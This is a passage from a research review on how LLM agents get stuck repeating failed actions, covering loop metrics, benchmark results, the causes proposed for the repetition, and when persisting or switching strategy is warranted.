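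For each of four models, a higher loop ratio had a statistically significant correlation with a lower AUV across individual FrozenLake tasks. TIDE concludes that avoiding loops is necessary but not sufficient for efficient improvement. Some tasks had few loops and a low AUV, which supports "not sufficient", but a correlation can't show that avoiding loops is necessary. Part of the correlation is also automatic, because every looped action uses up a step without progress and so lowers the AUV, whatever made the agent loop.

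### Does the history help?

An agent that repeats a failed action is making poor use of the run's history. TIDE's memory index measures how much that history helps. It is the agent's AUV with its full history minus its AUV with only the task description and the current observation.

In AlfWorld, the memory index was almost as large as the AUV. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 59.0 with its history and about zero without it, presumably because an agent that can't see the other rooms needs a record of what it found there. In the three puzzles, where the whole board is visible, the index was negative in 11 of 51 combinations of model and puzzle, so in those cases the agent did better without its history. Seven of the 11 were in FrozenLake. Most of the losses were small, but Phi-4-reasoning had an AUV in FrozenLake of 48.8 with its history and 70.7 without it, an index of −21.9. When TIDE limited agents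 to their most recent turns, about the last five gave them most of the benefit.

A negative index fits the idea that old mistakes in the context make new ones more likely, but it doesn't establish this. The index compares efficiency, not loop ratios, with and without the history, and a long record could hurt an agent in other ways, such as by making the current board harder to find among irrelevant details.

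### Loops on a screen

Large models have near-zero loop ratios in text environments, but they can loop much more often when they operate a phone or computer through its screen. TIDE calculated loop ratios from existing logs of such agents. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL looped in 32.6% of its actions on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looped in only 1.4% of its actions on one desktop benchmark, OSWorld, but in 21.6% on another, WindowsAgentArena.

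On OSWorld, UI-TARS-72B, a model trained to use screens, had an AUV of 26.3 over runs without loops and 5.3 over runs with them. This difference does not show how much the loops lowered AUV, since the runs with loops probably included harder tasks. About half of the looped actions were clicks, which TIDE interprets as a grounding problem, meaning that the agent cannot reliably locate the right spot on the screen. If so, the agent may be choosing the right next step but repeatedly missing the button.

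Screenshots also make the measure less exact. In the text environments, TIDE counts two states as the same if their text matches. For screenshots, it converts each image into a list of numbers that summarizes its content and counts two states as the same if their similarity reaches 0.999. A click that ticks one small box might therefore count as having changed nothing.

### Repeated commands and repeated reasoning

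A simpler method is to ignore the environment and check only what the agent writes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this method in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, which reports on tests that AI institutes from several governments ran together. In the cybersecurity tests, two openly released models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, attempted 119 hacking puzzles ten times each. Of these puzzles, 79 came from the Intercode benchmark and 40 from the harder Cybench benchmark.

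An attempt counted as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments in at least three consecutive turns. It counted as stagnant if two consecutive reasoning steps had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. For words, Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If two steps share 40 distinct words and each has five more of its own, the similarity is 40/50, or 80%, so the attempt counts as stagnant.

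| | Repeated tool calls | Stagnant reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 28.9% of attempts | 55.3% of attempts |
| Model F | 12.4% of attempts | 3.6% of attempts |

These figures can't be compared with TIDE's because they are shares of attempts, whereas TIDE's are shares of actions. An attempt with three identical, useless calls among 100 actions counts fully toward these figures, but its loop ratio in TIDE would be 2%.

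Seah and colleagues describe getting stuck in a "cognitive loop" as Model E's primary failure mode. However, the percentages cover all attempts, including successful ones, and Model E tended to do better than Model F, solving 67.5% of Intercode attempts against 56.5% in one set of baseline runs. Model E also had more chances to make three identical calls in a row, because it usually continued until it ran out of tokens on the puzzles it failed, whereas Model F often gave up much earlier.

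Two examples from the report show that the rules establish little on their own. In the repetition example, an agent entered the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. The agent was in a loop if the command had no effect, but it was making progress if each command moved a character one place further north. The rule can't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't take the command's result into account. In the stagnation example, an agent announced in two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls. It had called the tool for ending the attempt, and the attempt did not end. Its reasoning was repetitive, but the obstacle may have been a broken environment.

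A keyword search of the Intercode logs found signs of an environment problem, such as a missing file or a timeout, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Environment problems therefore don't readily explain why Model E repeated itself more than Model F.

Seah and colleagues also saw a link between repetition and giving up. Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed attempts under the standard prompt, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. In Model F, repetition often appeared to trigger quitting. A line of reasoning failed, the agent repeated itself, and then it stopped. They don't report how often this sequence occurred. Model F repeated itself less often than it gave up, so repetition can't have preceded every case of giving up. Running out of ideas might also lead an agent to do both, without one causing the other.

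A third measure in the exercise counts redundant tool messages, consecutive or not, by subtracting the number of distinct messages in an attempt from the total. Puzzles on which Model E sent many redundant messages had much lower average scores. But when the testers raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, which makes its output more random, the number of distinct messages rose by about 142% and the average score fell by about 39%.

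### Entering a loop and leaving it

A count of loops does not distinguish an agent that gets stuck briefly from one that never gets out. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) measured the two cases separately in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*. In the game, a model starts on one Wikipedia page and must reach another within 30 steps by following links. At each step, the prompt shows the current page's title, up to 50 links and a list of the pages already visited. The shortest possible routes take 3–4 steps on the easy level, 5–6 on medium and 7–8 on hard.

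A game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. Loop frequency is the share of games with a loop, and the recovery rate is the share of those games that the model still wins. On the medium level, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of games, but Kimi K2 won 29% of those games and Llama won 17%, a difference that loop frequency alone would not show. With 150 games at this level, that is about 32 recoveries for Kimi K2 and 19 for Llama, so the gap is unlikely to be only chance, although its size is uncertain.

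Recovery becomes much rarer as the game gets harder. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games and recovered in 62% of those. On the hard level it looped in 86% of games and recovered in 10%, while it won every hard game in which it did not loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games and recovered in 12%. (The paper also gives 1% for this rate, but only 12% is consistent with the model's overall success rate of 18%.)

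In the games that Ziomek and colleagues read closely, the two models nearly always noted in their reasoning that they had returned to an earlier page, but this often didn't get them out of the loop. In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, an Indian village, and spent most of steps 8 to 30 going back and forth between the pages for the nearby towns of Rewari and Bawal. In another, it chose the link to Athens from the Parthenon page at steps 9 and 15, with much the same argument both times. When it was on the Parthenon page again at step 26, it recognised the loop, chose Ephesus instead and won.

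Across models, success fell by about one percentage point for each extra point of loop frequency. Ziomek and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models are bad at replanning, but some of the relationship follows from how loops are defined. A player who backs out of a dead end to try a new link from a well-connected page has visited that page twice, although good replanning would look the same. Harder games also require more steps, which gives a model more chances to revisit a page. The recovery rate is better evidence about replanning because it uses the game's outcome to separate useful backtracking from being stuck. Even so, a model may lose after a loop because it doesn't know which pages link to the target, rather than because it can't change its plan.

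### Repairs that do not work

All of these rules can run automatically because they compare commands, words or states. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that warns of failure while an agent is still working, used a definition that requires judgement. AI agents labelled what went wrong in 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four benchmarks. The label "repeated unsuccessful repair" required at least two attempts to correct a problem, not necessarily identical, followed by evidence that the same problem persisted.

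The labellers found this in 119 of the 500 runs, or 24%. They could not assess 147 runs for lack of evidence, so the share is 34% of the runs they could assess. It varied a great deal by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs with repeated unsuccessful repair | Runs that could be assessed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 75 | 101 | 74% |
| TerminalBench | Command line | 19 | 102 | 19% |
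| SkillsBench | Varied tasks with written guides | 7 | 38 | 18% |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 18 | 112 | 16% |

Customer service may stand out because its conversations often consist of trying one remedy after another. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer's phone can't send picture messages. In a failed run, the agent kept attempting repairs but left the phone's network mode on 2G, then handed the customer over with the problem unsolved. In a successful run, the agent switched the phone to 4G/5G and restored the service.

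Of the 119 cases, 104 remained unresolved, 11 recovered and 4 were unclear. The recovery rate of about 9% can't be compared with the rates from the Wikipedia game because Huang and colleagues sampled only failed runs. This excluded any run in which the agent fixed its problem and completed the task. In the 11 recoveries, the agent solved that problem and then failed for another reason.

Two related labels were much rarer. In 13 runs, the agent received explicit corrective feedback and then repeated the same behaviour at least twice. In 23, it made at least two tool calls that the environment rejected as invalid, and in 16 of these it later got past the problem. The labels are only moderately reliable. Huang and colleagues checked that every quoted passage appeared in the logs, but this does not show that the labels were correct, and a second AI agent reviewed just 14 of the cases.

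### Missed loops and false alarms

The table shows how small changes in an agent's behaviour alter what each rule detects, using the earlier example of an agent that can't install version 3 of a package because its copy of Python is too old. The last two rows describe sensible behaviour.

| What the agent does | Three identical calls (Seah and colleagues) | Loop ratio (TIDE) | Repeated unsuccessful repair (Huang and colleagues) |
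|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the same install command five times | Detected | Detected | Detected, if a rerun counts as a repair |
| Runs five differently worded commands that all request version 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Blames the network and tries a new server, a proxy and a restart | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Starts a long installation and checks every minute whether it has finished | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged if the status text stays the same | Not flagged |
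| Calls an unreliable server and succeeds on the third try | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Not flagged |

TIDE's loop ratio does not count the reworded commands. Each one changes nothing and so forms a one-action cycle, but no two consecutive cycles contain the same action. Jaccard similarity might detect them if the agent justified each command in nearly the same words. It would probably miss the agent that blames the network, because that agent gives new reasons and takes new actions at every step while keeping the same diagnosis. A person or an AI labeller reading the log could notice the repeated diagnosis, but they would first need to know that the real obstacle was the copy of Python.

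Because of such misses, automatic counts may understate how often agents persist with a failed idea, particularly in stronger models. An agent that keeps rewording a failed command can have a loop ratio near zero and still be as stuck as one that repeats the command exactly. The low loop ratios of the largest models in TIDE are therefore good evidence that these models seldom repeat an action exactly, but much weaker evidence that they correct their mistakes.

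False alarms arise because waiting and retrying look like loops. Suppose an agent opens a status page that reads "running", then checks it ten times, and the text changes to "finished" only on the tenth check. The first nine checks change nothing, and eight of them repeat the previous check, so the loop ratio is 80% even though the agent did exactly what it should. If the page had a progress counter, every check would show a new state and the ratio would be zero, but the agent would still break the rule against three identical calls.

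Retries of an unreliable service are harder to judge. If each call independently has a one-in-two chance of failing, the first two calls will both fail in a quarter of runs, and an agent that retries until it succeeds will then make a third identical call. Five calls will be enough in 97% of runs. If the server is down for the day, all five calls will fail, but the first few failures look the same in the log in both situations.

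Loops are common and often legitimate in agent programs, so Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for dangerous ones, those with no effective limit. One program they describe calls the model again each time the model requests a web search, with no maximum number of searches. Their tool examined 6,549 projects, and they confirmed 68 such flaws in 47 of them. These flaws could let a scaffold run indefinitely, but the figures do not show whether any agent did.

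Hou and colleagues look for a cap on retries, which keeps a stuck agent from wasting its whole budget but doesn't show whether the retries were foolish. That depends on whether another try had a real chance of working and whether the agent had any way to know. Before counting the repetition against the agent, an evaluator may have to call the service independently or check what the error message disclosed.

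## What makes an agent repeat an action that has failed?

An agent may rerun a command that won't work for at least five reasons, and the logs look much the same in each case. Having the command in its context may make the model more likely to write it again, or a context full of mistakes may lead to further mistakes of all kinds. The agent may also explore too little, be unable to see that the action failed, or know of nothing else to try. Only some of these reasons would mean that the agent lacks an ability.

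### Copying and self-reinforcement

With greedy decoding, or a temperature of zero, a language model always picks the most probable next token. Older models that worked this way often ended up writing one sentence over and over. To find out why, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability of each word at each repetition. After a single copy, more than 90% of the words were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities then rose with almost every further copy until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the effect was stronger for sentences that the model had found likely to begin with, and an agent's own commands are text of that kind.

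Xu and colleagues called this rise in the probability of repetition the self-reinforcement effect. They reduced it by training the model on artificially repeated sentences and penalizing it when that probability rose.

Looping came back with models that reason at length before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if a sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, with greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. The small model looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

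Pipis and colleagues suspected that imperfect learning causes looping, since a perfect student would loop no more than its teacher. They trained small networks on a maze in which a walker picks one of five branches and returns to the start after each dead end. The training walks chose branches at random. The networks learned to do this almost correctly, but they kept a slight preference for certain branches from one visit to the next. Under greedy decoding, this preference sent them into the same dead ends repeatedly. They entered their most-visited branch about 12 times per maze and solved only 44% of the mazes. When decoding included some randomness, the visits fell to about two and success rose to 99%.

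Copying cannot fully explain this persistence. Greedy decoding never took the networks' second choice, so it never entered the record as a choice they could copy, yet it stayed the same across 60% of consecutive visits.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how loops begin, using 700 tasks they built that tend to provoke them, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles. In loops made of sentences rather than digits, the model typically could not find a solution but did not stop. It first repeated the same ideas in different words, and only later repeated itself word for word. By then most of the recent text was repetitive, and the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier text, concentrated on that recent text and kept the loop going. A detector based on the model's internal states caught 64–76% of such loops before the wording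 repeated, but also flagged 24–34% of normal responses.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, but Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models in a family loop more. This difference may depend partly on which families one compares. In Duan and colleagues' results, the loop rate of the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while that of the Qwen3 models stays near 30% at every size.

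All of these loops occur within a single piece of writing, whereas in an agent's run an error message comes between one attempt and the next and ought to discourage repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether it does in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test item contained a plausible but wrong tool call, such as one with a missing argument. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write that call before and after the transcript included the call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

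By replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, Gumaan could split this change, measured in log-probabilities, into two parts:

change = effect of having the call in the record + effect of marking it as failed

The presence of the failed call accounted for 83% of the change. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls made no useful difference, but replacing the literal call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. So these models repeated failed calls mostly because the call's exact text was present, not because they misread the error.

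It is less clear how often this makes an agent repeat itself. Under greedy decoding, the models repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, but nearly all the repeats came from three SmolLM2 models. Two of the other three models never repeated the call exactly. Gumaan also found a weaker effect in the larger model of each family and warned against extrapolating to models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

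If copying drives a loop, rewording the record should weaken the loop even when the information stays the same. The loop should also get harder to leave the longer it lasts. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) has a suitable design for checking the second prediction. It freezes runs at the third and sixth repetitions of an action and tests whether the agent then changes course. Both snapshots would need to come from the same run, because agents that reach a sixth repetition may just have harder tasks.

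### Earlier mistakes in the context

A model trained to continue text plausibly may also continue a series of mistakes with more mistakes. If so, any earlier mistake should make any later mistake more likely, even if the two share no words, which is a broader prediction than the one for copying.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that a planted error carried into later totals would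 not by itself make those answers count as wrong.

With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower on turn 100 than at the start because the context was longer. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect on turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, may have made these models less likely to continue whatever pattern they see. Or they may be protected because the software deletes their earlier reasoning, so they reason about each turn afresh. If the second explanation is right, a scaffold that keeps old reasoning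 in the context could remove that protection. The Qwen3 result also may not hold for other reasoning models, since one of them, Phi-4-reasoning, gained the most from losing its history in TIDE's memory index.

The effect also appears in agents, though it seems modest. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted failed actions into an agent's history in AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, without changing the state of the household. One inserted error lowered the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8 to 9. Inserting errors is necessary to test whether they cause failure, because hard tasks lead to more of both, so the two would be correlated even if errors in the context did no harm.

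Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled this effect. Those figures are much weaker evidence, because an agent that can't do a task at all will also make one mistake after another, and a reader can't tell from the log alone which of the two happened.

Models stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context. This suits tasks where only the last total matters, but would be risky where an agent needs to remember what it found earlier. Asking models to check their previous answers worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking used up their context, and it did almost nothing for the Qwen3 reasoning models.

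### Too little exploration

An agent may also repeat itself because it makes poor use of what it has learned about its options. Researchers study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The player must balance exploiting the option that looks best so far against exploring the others.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds with a basic prompt. In more than 60% of those games, it pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never again. Playing longer could not have corrected this, because GPT-4 could learn more about a button only by pressing it.

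The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average payoff. In a follow-up with 40 games per prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of about 3% of games with this prompt, and 12% when the raw history replaced the summary. Those percentages represent roughly one game and five games, so the summary's contribution is uncertain.

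It is debatable what this prompt's success shows about GPT-4's ability. A hint to explore is ordinary elicitation, but the summary tallies results for the model, which is part of the task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such a summary may be hard to produce in more complex environments. They also looked at single decisions to determine whether the failing configurations were too greedy or too indiscriminate, but could not tell.

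*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) distinguishes three ways of failing at such problems. Greediness means always choosing the action with the best average reward so far. Frequency bias means choosing the action that occurs most often in the context, even if its reward is low. The knowing-doing gap means working out the right action but then choosing a different one. In the experiments, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model overcame frequency bias but remained greedy.

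The test for the knowing-doing gap used a standard rule called UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which scores each option by its average payoff plus a bonus that is larger for options tried less often. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of tries so far and n is the number for that option. Suppose a player has pressed button A 20 times with 10 payoffs, and button B twice with none. A scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06 and B scores 0 + 1.76 = 1.76. A player following the rule presses B next, because two failures are weak evidence that it never pays. A greedy player, who considers only the averages, stays with A. The experimenters asked the model to write out the rule, calculate the scores and then act on them, so that they could compare its calculation with its choice.

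Greediness explains why an agent stays with an approach that partly works. It does not readily explain five identical failed installations, since the agent has no reason to prefer a command that has never worked. Frequency bias explains that case better, though it may be hard to distinguish from copying. The knowing-doing gap fits the Wikipedia game, in which models nearly always noted that they had returned to an earlier page but often carried on as before. A scaffold that makes an agent commit to its stated choice should help if the agent names a better action but doesn't take it, but it would not help an agent that can't name one.

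### Missing, ambiguous or unused feedback

Repeating an action can be reasonable if the agent can't see that the action failed or what effect it had. An action can also take effect even when the agent receives an error. For example, a message to a customer may be sent but the confirmation lost. In experiments with such faults, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the state of the outside system before each retry made this less common.

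Agents can also fail to repeat an action when they should. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied what open models did after a failed tool call. When the error was temporary and a plain retry was the right response, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Moving the same guidance to a different place in the conversation changed what models did next. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, success after visible errors rose by 10 to 14 percentage points when the software restated the error in a new turn and added a sentence on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. That sentence supplied the diagnosis, so the gain shows only that the models could follow one they were given.

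An agent can also lose feedback it has already received. Long runs outgrow the context, and many scaffolds then replace older steps with a summary. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. They counted a run as looping if any call returned the same result as an identical earlier call. The share of runs that looped was 29.0% with the full history and 57.3% with summaries.

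To test the cause, Chen and colleagues took 300 summarised histories and made two versions of each, one with the record of the latest tool call and one without. The model immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

This result differs from Gumaan's finding that a record makes repetition more likely, but the two experiments recorded different kinds of action. Gumaan planted calls that the models would rarely have written, so copying could only make those calls more likely. Chen and colleagues used calls the agent had just chosen itself, and without a record of having made such a call, it was likely to choose it again. Gumaan saw the same effect when the scaffold deleted the failed attempt and let the model retry, which made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. The experiments also used models of different sizes, and Chen and colleagues' calls, unlike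 Gumaan's, had not necessarily failed.

Some of the extra loops that appear when an agent's history is summarised may not be mistakes. If a summary drops a result that the agent still needs, calling the tool again is a sensible way to recover it, but it counts as a loop. *T1* (2026), which describes training an agent to use the command line, reports an extreme case. A faulty setting made 98.3% of the agent's attempts at a full summary fail, leaving only a fragment of the history. Agents redid finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Penalising the agents for long runs would not have fixed the setting.

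But agents also overlook evidence they still have. With summarisation, Qwen3-8B repeated a call in a quarter of its runs even though the call was still in its context word for word. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe a run from the literature in which an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The 72% and 88% figures cover only failed runs, so they leave out runs in which an agent noticed such evidence and recovered. An annotator looking for a contradiction may also find it more easily than an agent in the middle of a task.

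### No known alternative

An agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better action. Pipis and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that, at some point in a task, the training examples show an easy fallback, such as starting over, with probability p. Otherwise they show the correct next step, but the model can't predict which of n possible steps that is. Its best prediction gives the fallback probability p and each of the n steps probability (1 − p)/n. With greedy decoding, it takes the fallback whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n.

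In their maze with five branches, the training examples restarted 30% of the time and took the correct branch 70% of the time. A model that can't identify the correct branch gives each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 14%, so restarting, at 30%, is its most likely action. If it always takes the most likely action, it restarts, arrives at the same junction and restarts again. The trained network did much the same with greedy decoding and solved 5% of the mazes, fewer than the 20% it would have solved by guessing a branch. When the branches were shorter, the correct one was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

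More randomness breaks this sort of loop, but the agent still lacks the knowledge it needs. In a version whose examples included some wrong turns, the network's walks at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

One way to check whether an agent repeats itself because it can't find an alternative is to give another model the same situation. Pipis and colleagues took a response in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had got stuck, cut it just before the final loop, and had the model's teacher continue from there. The teacher made substantial progress, also with greedy decoding. Progress was therefore possible from that text, but the smaller model was less able to find the next step.

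Another way is to offer the agent alternatives. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment in which error messages that named the allowed alternatives raised one model's successful repairs from 14 of 50 tasks to 36. The increase suggests that the model could often use an alternative it had not found. It still failed the other 14 tasks, so a lack of options did not explain every failure.

In many loops, though, the agent has an alternative, because it uses one later. Chen and colleagues paired each repeated call with the first different, non-repeating action that the agent took later in the same run, and trained the model to prefer that action. The training used no examples from a better model, and the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. Part of the fall may be because the average run went from 15 steps to fewer than five, which left less room for repeats.

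The success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Most of this model's loops were therefore a habit that training could remove, but something else was keeping it from completing the tasks. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the same training cut loops from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%, so looping does seem to have kept that model from completing some tasks it was capable of.

### An experiment with false observations

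Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found that an agent needed more steps to solve a puzzle when its observations were more accurate, which suggests that agents don't loop mainly because they cannot see what their actions did. The agent had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. OpenAI's o1 chose the moves, and a robot arm carried them out. The model solved the puzzle in 80% of ten trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts' positions, but it took 11 steps to reach that rate with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description. It misread the outcome of about 22% of its moves from the images and 5% from the description.

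Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping. In a simulation with a different model, GPT-4o, they reversed the reported outcome of each move with a fixed probability, from 0% to 60%. With accurate reports, the agent succeeded in 23.3% of 30 trials. Success peaked at about 2.85 times that rate when 40% of reports were false, then declined. They defined a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that occurred at least twice in a trial. Loops appeared in about 80% of trials with accurate reports and were about 26% less common when 40% of reports were false. Across the experiment, loop frequency and success had a correlation of −0.69.

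The experimenters controlled the noise, so there is good reason to think it raised success in this puzzle. Because they did not control the loops, the correlation doesn't show whether noise helped by reducing them. Success may itself reduce loops, since a trial ends when the box opens and a shorter trial has less opportunity to contain a repeated sequence. False reports may also have pushed the agent to try parts it would otherwise have ignored, which could help in a puzzle with only four parts even if loops did no harm.

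A cleaner test would keep the reports accurate and block the repetition directly. Chen and colleagues tried something similar on CodeGym, using a scaffold that returned the earlier result instead of rerunning an identical call. Qwen3-8B still proposed repeated calls about as often as before, and its success rate was 25.3%, compared with 25.1% without the scaffold. The model and task were different from those in the lockbox experiment, so the result may not apply there, but it shows that blocking repeated actions does not necessarily lead to success.

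The lockbox result fits copying and weak exploration better than missing feedback. When a part does not move, an accurate report shows the agent the same state as before, so it may well make the same choice. A false report changes the context and may change the choice, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the puzzle. Zenkri and Brock therefore warn against interpreting the higher score as better reasoning.

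### Telling the mechanisms apart

The table applies the five mechanisms to the agent that ran the same install command five times, though it kept failing because the agent's version of Python was too old. Each test starts from a saved copy of the run just after a failure and changes one thing.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Separating test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The agent repeats the command less if the record describes the failed attempt without quoting it | Keep the quoted command but replace the error with a neutral acknowledgement; if copying dominates, repetition stays high |
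| Earlier mistakes | The agent makes fewer errors of every kind if its history contains fewer mistakes | Plant unrelated mistakes in a clean history and see whether it handles the install error worse |
| Too little exploration | The agent tries other commands if it gets a tally of its attempts and a hint to explore | Give the hint and the tally separately, and compare the action it says is best with the one it takes |
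| Missing feedback | The agent stops repeating once it has a clear error message and a full record | Restore the message or the record without adding advice |
| No known alternative | The agent still fails after all these changes, perhaps with more varied commands | Sample many next actions; if none addresses the Python version, offer a list of remedies with the right one among several wrong ones |

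Of the possible causes of repetition, not knowing an alternative is the most likely to be a capability limit. If the agent never proposes a workable remedy across many samples, even with a clear error message and a clean record, it cannot find one under the conditions tested. If it then picks the right remedy from a list, the limit is in coming up with remedies, not in recognising or applying them.

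Copying and the influence of earlier mistakes are better regarded as habits than as capability limits if rewording the record, shortening the history or letting the model reason removes them. Evidence from retraining is less direct because, by Harding and Sharadin's standard, a retrained model is a different model. Missing feedback is a fault in the scaffold or the environment. It limits the agent as built but is not evidence about the model. Weak exploration could be a habit or a capability limit. If a hint is enough to fix it, it was a habit, but an agent that explores only when other software tallies its results may be unable to keep track of them itself.

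These causes can also act in sequence. In Duan and colleagues' account, an impasse starts the loop and self-reinforcement keeps it going, so the repetition comes from both a missing ability and a tendency to repeat. Breaking the loop would then return the agent to the impasse.

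## When does changing strategy, or giving up, show a limit?

An agent that gets out of a loop still has to choose, after a failure, whether to try again, try something else or stop. Any of these can be right, depending on how likely each option is to work given what has already happened.

Suppose an agent can approach a problem in two ways. Approach A has a 0.6 chance of being workable, and if it is workable, each try succeeds half the time. Approach B has a 0.15 chance of succeeding on its first try. A starts well ahead, because its first try succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. But each failure is evidence that A isn't workable. By Bayes' rule, after n failures

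P(A is workable) = (0.6 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.6 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.4)

and the chance that the next try succeeds is half of that.

| Failures of A so far | Chance that A is workable | Chance that the next try of A succeeds | Better next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 | A |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | B |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | B |

If the agent always picks the strategy more likely to succeed on the next try, it should try A twice and switch to B if both tries fail. A third try of A is only slightly less likely to succeed than a first try of B (0.14 against 0.15), but the losses add up if the agent keeps repeating A. If B keeps its 0.15 chance on every further try, two tries of A followed by four of B succeed 71% of the time, while six tries of A succeed 59% of the time. Switching sooner might be better if the agent would learn from its first try of B and do much better on the second,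 which next-try odds don't take into account.

The calculation assumes that a workable approach fails only by chance. The answer changes if the error is deterministic, meaning that it recurs whenever the agent runs the same command under the same conditions. A then either always works or never does, so one failure lowers its chance of success from 0.6 to zero, and the agent should switch at once. The agent whose copy of Python is too old for the package it needs is in this position. If the error message instead shows that A is sound and the server is briefly overloaded, A's chance of success stays at 0.5 after any number of failures, and switching to B would be a mistake.

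So neither persistence nor switching is good in itself. Because an agent has to guess these probabilities, an evaluator can't fairly expect it to switch at exactly the right moment. A choice counts against the agent only when it clearly departs from what the evidence supports.

### Card sorting

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study what people do when a method stops working. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) adapts the test for language models. The player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and has to work out the rule by learning only whether each match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning.

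Suppose the four cards show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and the new card shows two red crosses. The player can match it to the triangle by colour, to the stars by number or to the yellow crosses by shape. If the rule has just changed from colour to shape, the player can't avoid the first error. A careful player then makes at most one more, by trying number before shape. A player who keeps sorting by colour is perseverating, which means sticking to a rule after it stops working.

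*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) distinguishes switching too little from the opposite mistake, a set-loss error, in which the player abandons the correct rule right after positive feedback. The test can therefore detect both mistakes.

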